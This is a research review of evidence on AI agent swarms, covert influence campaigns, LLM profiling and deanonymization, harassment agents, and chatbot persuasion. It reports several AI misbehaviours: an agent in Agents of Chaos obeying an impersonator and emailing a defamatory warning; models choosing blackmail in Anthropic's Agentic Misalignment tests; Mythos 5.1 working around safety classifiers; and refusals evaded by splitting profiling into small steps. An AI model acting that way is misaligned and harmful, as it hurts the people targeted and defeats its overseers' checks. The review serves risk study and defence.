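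Simon and Altay's best evidence comes from legitimate campaigns, which have far more money than most covert ones. More than $15 billion went into the 2024 American election cycle. An analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on voters' choices in general elections, and nine further experiments gave the same average. When researchers removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. An eight-month advertising campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters changed turnout only slightly. Simon and Altay add that people tend to think others are more gullible than themselves, which may be why predictions of mass manipulation sound so convincing.

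This evidence is strong for general elections, in which voters already know the parties and hear from both sides. It is weaker against the swarm argument, because an advert openly comes from a campaign, while a swarm would pretend to be the voter's neighbours. There is little evidence on whether this disguise makes a big difference, and it is one of the main points on which both sides need more.

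Research suggests that most people don't interact with covert accounts. Grinberg (2026), in *Who is falling for foreign influence?*, followed 664,744 registered American voters on Twitter from 2017 to 2021 and found that 3.8% had interacted with accounts that Twitter identified as covert state operations. Those campaigns mostly predate good language models. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the research company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that AI had helped newer campaigns produce more content, faster. They call the output "AI slop" in the report's subtitle, though researchers had expected AI to make campaigns better and more deceptive.

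However, persuasion may be the wrong test. Jackson and Hendrix describe today's Russian operations as mostly trying to change what people talk about, and only rarely what they believe. In an April essay for TIME, summarised in Boston Global Forum's *When Virality Is The Message* (2026), DiResta similarly argued that the aim is often for content to go viral, and that people share it because it is funny or shocking, whether or not they believe it. Such a campaign doesn't need trust, but it still needs attention, so this answers only part of the objection. Chatbots that repeat planted claims also get around the trust problem, because users hear the claims from a source they already rely on.

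The attention objection largely fails for attacks on private individuals. Simon and Altay wrote about national elections in democracies, where success takes thousands or millions of readers. A smear may need only one reader, such as the target's employer, and an agent can email them the link. Many people also have so little written about them online that a new page could appear near the top of a search for their name. Trust remains an obstacle, because an employer can ignore an anonymous blog. But the employer may know nothing else about the person, whereas voters already have views about a presidential candidate.

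### Ten agents and a hashtag

Simulations can test the narrower claim that agents will work as a team without a person directing them. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, built an imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model. Ten campaign agents had to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at first. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts in the 2020 election. Half leaned towards the campaign and half against it.

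The campaign agents worked under three conditions. In the first, they knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they held a private discussion every five rounds, where they reviewed figures on how their posts had done and proposed tactics. A separate agent merged these proposals into a ranked list of five. Each condition had three runs of 50 rounds.

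Orlando and colleagues concluded that knowing one's teammates produced nearly as much coordination as deliberating with them. As a test of this conclusion, the last column of the table shows how much of the improvement from the first condition to the third the agents had already achieved in the second.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Group discussion | Gain achieved with teammates known |
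|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of ties among campaign agents | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 100% |
| Positive tone of their comments to one another | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 73% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | 61% |
| Overlap in what campaign agents re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 43% |
| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 42% |

So the conclusion holds well for how tightly the agents connected with one another. Discussion further increased the spread of the message by about as much as knowing the names had. But with three runs per condition, some of these differences may be noise, especially for the hashtag, where results in the first condition varied widely between runs.

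The paper also describes the second condition inconsistently. The main text states that no group received coordination guidelines, but the appendix says the prompt with the teammates' names contained "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the agents had more than a list of names, and their teamwork is less surprising.

Even the agents that knew only the goal directed 82% of their re-shares to one another, although nobody had told them who their allies were. Choosing at random among the other 49 accounts would have produced about 18%. The hashtag probably identified their allies, since no one else had it at the start. An operator could therefore get much of the effect of a command structure by giving every agent the same slogan, and investigators would have no messages between the agents to find.

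Coordination brought more re-shares from ordinary users, but not more comments or a broader audience. Over 80% of users who already leaned towards the campaign picked up the hashtag after seeing at most ten campaign posts. Opponents took longer, and using a hashtag doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with it.

In these studies, the discussions come closest to agents revising their own tactics, which none of the reports on real campaigns has documented. The agents decided to boost posts that were already doing well, keep their messages consistent and pair up members with different strengths. These tactics are standard, and the software determined when the agents met and which figures they looked at, but no person suggested the tactics to them.

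### Simulating whole campaigns

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a campaign in ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. Three of the researchers also worked on the Science article, which had called for this kind of simulation. Their main experiments used 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 campaign agents, with a manager agent that read progress summaries and issued guidance but never posted. All of these ran on Google's Gemma 4 31B model. The researchers paired each of 13 runs with a campaign with a matching run without one, and compared how far the civilians' attitudes moved on a scale from 0 to 10.

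One campaign tried to raise trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and moved them by 0.130 and 0.132 points more than in the matching runs. The other tried to lower trust in public institutions and moved it by 0.336 points. All three results were statistically significant, but none was large, at 1.3% to 3.4% of the scale. Each civilian had roughly 50 to 60 measured encounters with posts.

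The size of these effects depends on a rule that the researchers wrote. When a civilian encounters a post, a language model judges whether it is relevant, which way it points and how persuasive it is. The program then calculates the change in attitude by multiplying several numbers, including the post's persuasiveness, the civilian's trust in its source, the judge's confidence and a fixed update rate. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.1, and every other factor set to 1, the civilian moves by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016 points. If the researchers set the update rate at 0.2 instead, the civilian would move twice as far. A result of 0.336 therefore can't be an estimate of the effect on real people, and Olejnik and colleagues explicitly say that it isn't.

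The rule also makes it likely that a campaign will have some effect, because relevant posts that push in one direction move attitudes in that direction. The more informative results include how many civilians interacted with a campaign agent and how often an encounter changed an attitude. About half the civilians had such an interaction. In the campaign about public institutions, 90% of the measured encounters changed an attitude, compared with 29% to 34% in the other campaign.

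The figure of 100,000 civilians that accompanies the study comes from a single larger test, which also included 10,000 campaign agents and showed that the software could run at that size. The evidence about attitudes comes from the smaller runs.

In *IO Factory*, people chose the agents' objective, and the program fixed the order of the phases and checked every action against a list of permitted ones. In the terms used for real operations, this is delegation within narrow bounds.

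A University of Murcia team gave its agents even less autonomy. *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues, May 2026) describes networks of 1,000 agents in which fixed rules decided when the agents acted and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the text. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether agents can run a campaign by themselves. It is useful because it measures reach separately from changes in belief as the attackers' share of the accounts rises from 0% to 45%, with five runs at each level.

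Of the three types of campaign, amplifying a view that was already popular reached the most agents, and replying to a popular view with an opposing one changed beliefs the most. Introducing a new story needed the most accounts, and reached over 80% of the ordinary agents only when attackers held 30% of the network. Agreement with the new story fell over time even without attackers, and a small campaign mainly slowed the fall. The three types also dealt with different subjects, from immigration to the war in Ukraine, and Buitrago López and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the differences.

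Their score for belief change may be flawed. They asked the model five questions about each agent's view of a claim, normalised the five answers and measured how much the set differed before and after. If normalising meant dividing each answer by the total, as it often does, an agent that went from 0.2 to 0.8 on all five questions would score zero despite a large change in belief, because its answers would still be in the same proportions.

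### What simulated audiences leave out

The results on coordination probably carry over to real platforms better than the results on audiences. Campaign agents would be language models in both settings, and there is no obvious reason why agents that support one another in a simulation would stop doing so on X. But the simulation also uses language models to represent ordinary users, and these may not react as people do.

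Attackers also control a very large share of the network in the simulations. Campaign agents made up 20% of the accounts in Orlando's study and 9% in *IO Factory*. If a platform had 10 million accounts in a country, 9% would be about 900,000 fake accounts, while IntelEye's 1,000 working accounts would be 0.01%.

Campaign posts also get attention easily in these small simulations. Orlando's agents received up to 100 recommended posts per round from a network of only 50 accounts, so a campaign post had little competition. The sceptics' main objection is that real posts compete with many others. Even very good coordination between agents is not evidence against that objection if the simulated audience reads nearly everything.

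Unlike people, simulated users have no friends outside the network and never get bored or log off. In *IO Factory*, the same model wrote the campaign's messages, played the civilians and judged how persuasive the messages were, so its ratings may be biased towards the kind of argument it writes. The researchers have not yet checked those ratings against human ones. They also did not include moderation as a defence, so the platform never tried to remove the campaign agents.

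Others have sometimes drawn stronger conclusions from such work than it can support. The World Economic Forum, for example, called the danger of disinformation swarms "not hypothetical" and cited a University of Southern California simulation in which 500 agents promoted a candidate. The candidate, the voters and the network were all simulated. This may be a larger version of Orlando's study, which had 50 agents.

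None of the three studies simulated an attack on a private person, and the Science article's claim about harassment by swarm remains untested in simulation. A simulation with one target, a few colleagues and an employer would be much smaller than one of an election.

### Evidence that would decide between the sides

The two sides make different predictions about real accounts. If swarms are as capable as Schroeder and colleagues fear, accounts run by adaptive agents should gain more genuine followers and replies than scripted accounts that started at the same size, and the gap should widen as the agents learn. If the sceptics are right, the volume of posts will rise while genuine engagement stays roughly flat. Platforms could test this by comparing networks they have already removed, without experimenting on the public. To know which accounts agents had run, they would need logs from an AI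 company or, for open-weight models, from the operator.

Logs could also settle how much the agents decide. A revealing log would show agents dropping a failed tactic, trying one that nobody had suggested, and reaching more real people with it. In simulation, agents have looked at their results and proposed tactics, but none of the three studies reports that they dropped a tactic because it had failed. Sceptics mainly doubt that new tactics would reach more real people. The evidence so far supports them, because the published campaigns that did reach large audiences mostly borrowed those audiences from state media, established accounts or real publications.

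If the cost argument is right, more private individuals will be attacked, including more obscure ones, and each attack will reach hardly anyone. Testing this would require a count of the people attacked, including those whom nobody would previously have paid $500 to hurt. Neither the platforms nor the AI companies publish such a count.

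## Whether agents will investigate and attack a person when tested

How many private individuals get attacked will depend on cost and on what agents can and will do. Researchers have tested whether agents can profile someone, whether they will attack a person when asked, and whether they will do so unasked. Agents are clearly good at profiling. Their response to a request for an attack varies with the model and with how the request is put. There is little test evidence about attacks on someone's reputation that nobody requested.

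### Profiles from a name and an employer

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the names and main affiliations of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found an average of 96 facts about each person, and human checkers judged 93% of them correct. It took about 21 minutes and cost less than $3 per person. Human experts took about 18 minutes and found 15 facts per person, all correct. When the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, it took five minutes and found 70 facts.

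Computer scientists leave an unusual amount of material online, so the researchers repeated the test with 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations. The agent found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of what it reported about them. From one volunteer's posts about cafés and restaurants, it worked out their weekly commute, where their family lived and roughly how much they earned, although no single post contained any of this information.

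At 93% accuracy, a profile of 96 statements contains about seven false ones. Those errors may not matter to an advertiser, but they matter a lot in an accusation, because the many correct details make the false ones easier to believe.

Refusals rarely stopped the researchers' agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request for a profile in Google's own Deep Research product, but only about one in 30 in the researchers' agent, which divided the work into small steps that each looked like ordinary reading and note-taking. Adding an instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks made almost no difference; the highest refusal rate for any model at any step was 7%. All these models are now old, and newer ones might refuse more often, but the more recent identification tests described below give little reason to expect that.

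### Linking anonymous accounts to names

People write things under a pseudonym that they would not write under their own name, so an old anonymous account can supply material for a smear once its owner is identified. Studies of this risk report recall, the share of people whom the attacker correctly identifies, and precision, the share of the attacker's identifications that are right. An attacker who names only the obvious cases will have high precision and low recall.

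Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, selected 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent with web search to identify each user. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

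They also searched in the other direction, which matters more when an attacker already has a target. Starting from the LinkedIn profiles of 987 people, their system searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts and found 45% of those people at 99% precision. An older method that did not use language models found 0.1%.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested newer models on 822 synthetic interviews. Each interview drew on public information about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit, so the researchers knew the interviewee's identity. Human judges could not tell the synthetic interviews from real ones. The researchers explicitly instructed each model to identify the interviewee, and the best five of 15 configurations succeeded in 47% to 48% of cases. Two of those five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

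More than half of the names the strongest models proposed were wrong. But the models also rated their confidence, and 89% to 97% of the claims that six of them marked as high-confidence were right. An attacker could therefore discard most of the wrong guesses without checking them by hand.

### What the figures mean for an ordinary person

Success varied enormously with whom the researchers were looking for.

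| People in the test | Number | Matched correctly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users who had linked to LinkedIn (Lermen and colleagues) | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| The same kind of user, starting from LinkedIn (Lermen and colleagues) | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Scientists who described past research in anonymised interviews (Lermen and colleagues) | 33 | 27% | 82% |
| Scientists, creative workers and others in the full set of interviews (Wen and Li) | 1,250 | 3.4% | Unknown |
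| Reddit users, compared only by the films they discussed (Lermen and colleagues) | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

Most of the people in the tests with high figures had public careers and had not tried to hide. The 3.4% is probably closer to the risk for someone who has given one anonymous interview. It is a minimum, because nobody knows who the other interviewees are and some correct guesses may have gone unverified. The risk also grows the more a person writes. In the film test, at 90% precision, the system matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

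The precision figures need more care than the recall figures, because nearly all of these tests guaranteed that a match existed. On a real site, many accounts belong to people the attacker has no way of finding. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this, which in plain notation is:

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + p × w + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of accounts that have a match, r is recall, w is the share of matchable accounts for which the attacker gives a wrong name, and f is the share of unmatchable accounts for which the attacker gives any name.

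Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker checks 10,000 accounts and only 100 have a match. The attacker names 50 of the 100 correctly and two wrongly, and also puts names to 198 (2%) of the 9,900 accounts without a match. Only 50 of the 250 names are right, a precision of 20%, and the other 200 people could be blamed for posts they didn't write. If all 10,000 accounts had a match, the same error rates would give a precision of 96%.

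A cautious attacker can avoid most of these mistakes by making fewer claims. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find about 9% of the users who had one, with 90% precision. An attacker who doesn't mind accusing the wrong person has no reason to limit their claims this way.

Removing names from a text gives limited protection. Wen and Li masked names and other named entities in a sample of interviews that models had previously identified, and at least one model still identified 85% of them. Instructing the models to respect privacy worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the agent had already retrieved it. An agent with a lasting memory could write that name into its notes, even if it never tells the user.

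Agents can also identify people without being asked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents anonymised records, a second source with overlapping details and an ordinary analysis task. Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. The researchers had built the files so that a match existed, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in everyday office work. But it shows that a model can treat identifying someone as part of doing a task well. A privacy instruction made the agents less likely to identify people but also made them worse at their task.

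### Harassment on request

*AgentHarm*, an early test of whether agents will do harm, contains 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including harassment. *Helpful to a Fault* points out that such tests mostly put the whole task into a single prompt, so they miss how an agent can end up helping with something illegal over several exchanges.

Harassment usually takes several exchanges too. In *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*, Padhi, Lu and colleagues (2025) had one agent play a harasser and another the victim for up to ten turns. They used two models that are now old, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The simplest version gave the harasser only its role and a goal. Other versions added past abusive conversations to its memory, told it to plan its tactics, or trained the model on abusive dialogue. Another language model judged whether the harasser had produced abuse.

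| What the researchers added | Llama: attacks that succeeded | Gemini: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Role and goal only | 64% | 39% |
| Memory of abusive conversations | 64% | 99.6% |
| Planning and acting in alternating steps | 61% | 98% |
| Training on abusive dialogue | 96% to 97% | 95% to 99% |

Training on abuse removed most of both models' resistance, which matters for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can retrain it. More surprisingly, giving the models an abusive history to continue eliminated Gemini's lead in resistance but made almost no difference to Llama. Two models are too few to say which result is typical. If Gemini's is, an agent that has stored a hostile exchange in its notes might be more dangerous than its persona file would lead one to expect.

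Most of the abuse was insults and hostile language aimed directly at the victim, and sexual harassment was rare. The study therefore doesn't measure whether a model would research a real person and publish a plausible false accusation. Such an accusation might contain no insults, so a model that refuses to call someone an idiot could still agree to write a measured post about their supposed prejudice.

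### Anthropic's tests of influence campaigns

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports three tests of increasing difficulty. The easiest used 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In a harder test, a simulated user worked towards an influence operation over several turns, as a real operator might. The scores fell to 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet.

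A score of 94% is good for a single conversation but less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of getting some improper help, 12 attempts would give about a 52% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and the test leaves out Anthropic's account monitoring. But the operators in Anthropic's investigations reworded their requests after refusals, so resistance to repeated attempts is the more relevant measure.

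In the most difficult test, models had to plan and run a whole campaign without human prompts. With safeguards, Anthropic's latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, and Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the Mythos Preview results, reports that the model struggled alone to manage a network of personas, coordinate the delivery of content and deceive people individually at scale.

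In July, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a document on the model's safety tests, reported that a version without safeguards was "well below" the ability needed to run an autonomous operation. This result is not comparable with the one for Opus 4.7, so it doesn't show a decline. Anthropic had updated the test and changed the measure from completing half of a list of tasks to running a campaign.

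The public cannot use the versions of Claude that were tested without safeguards, but their results suggest what an open-weight model of similar ability could do once someone removed its safeguards, as the operators in the New York Times investigation reportedly did. By Anthropic's measurements, such a model could do much of the work but would still need people.

These tests are mostly about politics. The closest they come to an attack on an individual is in the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, where Anthropic introduced 16 new scenarios with ten conversations each. The scenarios include profiling dissidents and activists, and even partial help counts as a failure. Without a system prompt (standing instructions added by a provider or developer), Mythos 5.1 did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, on Anthropic's multi-turn tests overall. It did worse in a separate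 category on tracking and surveillance. Reviewers found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

In one example, the model helped with legitimate messaging for a social media campaign but refused to produce the coordinated posting schedule and invented account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. That refusal would hinder a network of fake personas, but would do much less to stop a smear from a single account.

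### Attacks that nobody requested

*Agents of Chaos* comes closest to testing whether live agents will defame someone. Twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. All six had email accounts, lasting memory and access to a chat server.

The one clear case of defamation came just after the two weeks. Natalie Shapira, one of the researchers, posed as the owner of an agent named Ash and told it, as an emergency, that someone called "Haman Harasha" was trying to harm the owner and all Jews. She told Ash to warn all its contacts and to get other agents to write about the man on Moltbook. Ash replied that it was "acting immediately" and emailed its full mailing list. Within minutes, other participants were asking Shapira about the message. The only reason Ash did not post on Moltbook was that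 the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason.

The name is Hebrew for "Haman the Wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther, so no real person suffered. Ash attacked at the request of someone who had no authority over it. An outsider can therefore turn an agent against a third person without its operator knowing.

Another researcher persuaded Ash to follow a shared rulebook that the researcher could edit, then added a list of banned people with alleged offences such as violence. When asked to enforce the list, Ash removed those people from the chat server, again acting on accusations that someone else had supplied.

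The agents refused other requests. One refused to publish a fake system alert because it recognised the alert as an attempt to spread disinformation to other agents. Ash failed on a much simpler request, a plain message from someone who appeared to be its owner. The newest models may share this weakness to some degree. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, identifies accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1.

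The study did record one case of an agent judging a named person without being asked. After a routine reminder to check their email, the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, posted summaries of their recent work. Doug then warned Mira that Shapira was "running the same pattern on both of us" and called it social engineering. Doug was right, and the warning stayed on the laboratory's server, but a false warning posted on a public blog could have damaged her reputation.

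None of the documented cases shows an agent starting a false accusation by itself, but the agents had few opportunities to do so. People initiated most of their actions, and software faults often stopped scheduled tasks from running. Even after the researchers fixed the set-up, the agents usually asked for instructions and did not organise their own work over time unless told to. But *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), a companion page to the Agents of Chaos study, lists a 13,000-word analysis of Moltbook by the agent Ash that no researcher had requested.

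This gives some support to sceptics about the matplotlib case, because agents running on the same software in the same month rarely took the initiative. But MJ Rathbun's operator reported telling the agent to respond without asking, so its instructions may explain the difference.

The older evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), partly reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Anthropic gave models considerable autonomy and then obstructed their goals. In the blackmail scenario, the model could try to prevent an impending event. Models from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to blackmail, spy or do other serious harm. Anthropic attributed this to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion. At the time, it knew of no such case in real use.

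Blackmail is closer to the matplotlib attack than harassment on request is, because no one tells the model to put pressure on the person who stands in its way. But blackmail works only while the information stays private, whereas MJ Rathbun published its accusations straight away and demanded nothing in exchange for silence.

The commentary on the 5.1 system card reports that Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's newest models, sometimes worked around safety classifiers to finish a task. It scored better overall than Mythos 5 on automated tests of behaviour, but slightly worse than Opus 5. Working around a classifier is not an attack on a person, but a volunteer who closes a pull request can also prevent an agent from finishing its task. It would be useful to know whether a model that works around classifiers is more likely to attack that volunteer.

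### How far staged tests predict real behaviour

The blackmail tests can show that a model is capable of choosing to harm someone, but they can't be used to estimate how often real agents would do so. Their scenarios combine a threatened goal, a person in the way and a means of hurting that person, and this combination may be rare in ordinary use. The matplotlib case slightly weakens the objection that such tests are contrived, because its circumstances were mundane.

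Models may also realise that they are being tested. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent answered a suspicious email with "If this is a test of whether I'll fall for social engineering: I won't." Such suspicion could make a test understate the danger, if the model behaves better than it would in real use because it thinks researchers are watching, or overstate it, if the model plays a villain because it thinks the scenario is fictional. On this point, Ash's email is stronger evidence than a simulated conversation, because Ash was using a real account and real people received the message.

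Another objection is that testers often tell the agent to be hostile. In the study by Padhi and colleagues, even the mildest version told the harasser to harass. Real operators write hostile instructions too, so this is a fair test of what an agent does when someone wants an attack, but it doesn't show what an agent does when nobody wants one. MJ Rathbun's persona file fell between these two cases because it was combative but didn't tell the agent to attack anyone. None of these studies tested a file like that.

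The profiling results are consistent with the matplotlib case, since MJ Rathbun needed far less information than the agents in *Profiling for Pennies* collected. If the operator ordered the attack, Ash's email makes it less surprising that an agent complied. If nobody ordered it, the case goes beyond anything in *Agents of Chaos*, and the blackmail tests are the closest precedent.

Repeating the same rejection would be a more direct test, but it would take many runs. If an agent never attacks in n independent runs, the usual rule of thumb puts its true attack rate below about 3 divided by n, with 95% confidence. After 100 runs without an attack, a rate of up to about 3% would still be possible, and ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such runs. If 100,000 agents were each rejected once in a year, a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean about 100 people attacked.

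Such a test would also help to show whether the agent or its operator decided to attack Shambaugh. If agents with MJ Rathbun's persona file attacked in a third of runs, there would be little need to suppose that the operator had ordered it. If they never attacked in 3,000 runs, those who doubt that the agent acted on its own would have a much stronger case.

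## Whether the content changes minds or damages reputations

An AI agent's accusation or campaign works only if readers believe it. Researchers have measured how chatbots change political opinions across tens of thousands of conversations. There is much less evidence about posts from fake accounts, and even less about how an agent's false accusation affects a private person.

### What one conversation can do

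*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Adults in Britain rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive chat. Across 76,977 responses and 707 issues, the AI moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points in about nine minutes. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of chats with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

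Views of well-known politicians seem harder to move. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in Nature, reports that support moved by 2 to 3 points out of 100 and that about a third of that shift remained after a month. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* puts the shift in Canada and Poland at about ten points. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard a lot about both candidates. Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

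*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had a reason to try hard, most of whom competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat on a neutral subject, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
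|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI won by writing more, averaging 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. Its replies also appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Social media posts are often about that short, so AI may have little advantage there over a skilled human writer, except that it is far cheaper.

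The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test, AI raised the average donation to a charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for canvassers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

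### Personalisation and accuracy

Agents can profile people for a few dollars, so it matters whether tailoring a message to its reader makes it more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the model information about the participant increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found shifts of 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear advantage for tailored messages over a single generic one. An earlier paper, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, offers some evidence for tailoring. In one of its experiments, people were willing to donate somewhat more to politicians whose messages matched their ideology.

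Profiling readers therefore seems to add little to political persuasion. But someone planning a smear profiles the target to get material for accusations, so these results don't show that profiling is any less dangerous in smears.

Instructing models to pack their replies with facts increased persuasion the most but also made the models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o received this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI using all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

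Lying itself did not seem to help, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making many claims quickly. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied. Readers of a smear may be no better at noticing false claims.

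An operator doesn't need a leading model for any of this. In the 2025 experiments, a second model chose the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies each time from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### From a paid chat to a passing post

These experiments measure the effects of a conversation. Participants are paid to take part, and they read the model's replies and can raise objections, which it answers. Someone scrolling past a post from a fake account hasn't agreed to a conversation. They may stop reading after a few words or distrust a stranger, and the next post they see may say the opposite.

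Participants in the 2025 experiments who only read a 200-word message from GPT-4o also changed their views. A chat was 41%, or 2.94 points, more persuasive, which implies that the message shifted views by about 7 points. But these participants had been asked to read it. If only one in 50 people who see a post read it that carefully and react as the participants did (an invented figure), the average shift among everyone who sees it would be 7 ÷ 50 = 0.14 points. If 40% of that lasted a month, as it roughly did for the chats, about 0.06 points would remain.

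*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that more closely resembles reading a thread. Its 391 participants read three comments from their peers on basic income, penalty shoot-outs or weight-loss drugs. Their opinions changed little overall and moved slightly towards the middle. The comments did not come from a campaign, so the result is better evidence about reading comment threads than about propaganda.

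The best test of the gap is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for eight weeks. One group's chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

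Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a hypothetical ballot measure to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would shift support by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation would shift it by about 21.

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. But this rarity explains only part of the gap. Adjusting for the people who never saw the arguments raises the estimate to only 0.068, and users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to mention basic income were no more persuaded. A passing mention may be much weaker than an argument. The sentences that named basic income totalled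 a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although they didn't use it less during the study.

The study covered one low-profile subject, and the participants knew they were being studied. A fake account also differs from a chatbot because it can raise any subject but speaks to people who never asked for its help. Still, the result is a strong reason not to estimate a post's influence by multiplying the effect of a paid chat by the number of people who see the post.

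### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

University of Zurich researchers tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts replied to posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite others to argue with it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. For each post, models wrote 16 replies and another model picked the best one. According to the team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a researcher reviewed every comment.

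Posters on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView award a delta to comments that change their view. AI replies based only on the post earned a delta 17% of the time. The rate was 18% for replies that also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their past posts. It was 9% for replies from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, and 3% for human comments.

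These figures suggest that AI can argue well on a real forum, but they are weak evidence of how well. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it excluded posts that were later deleted. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining sample would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. A delta also doesn't show how far a view moved or whether the change lasted, and people who post on the forum have invited others to change their minds.

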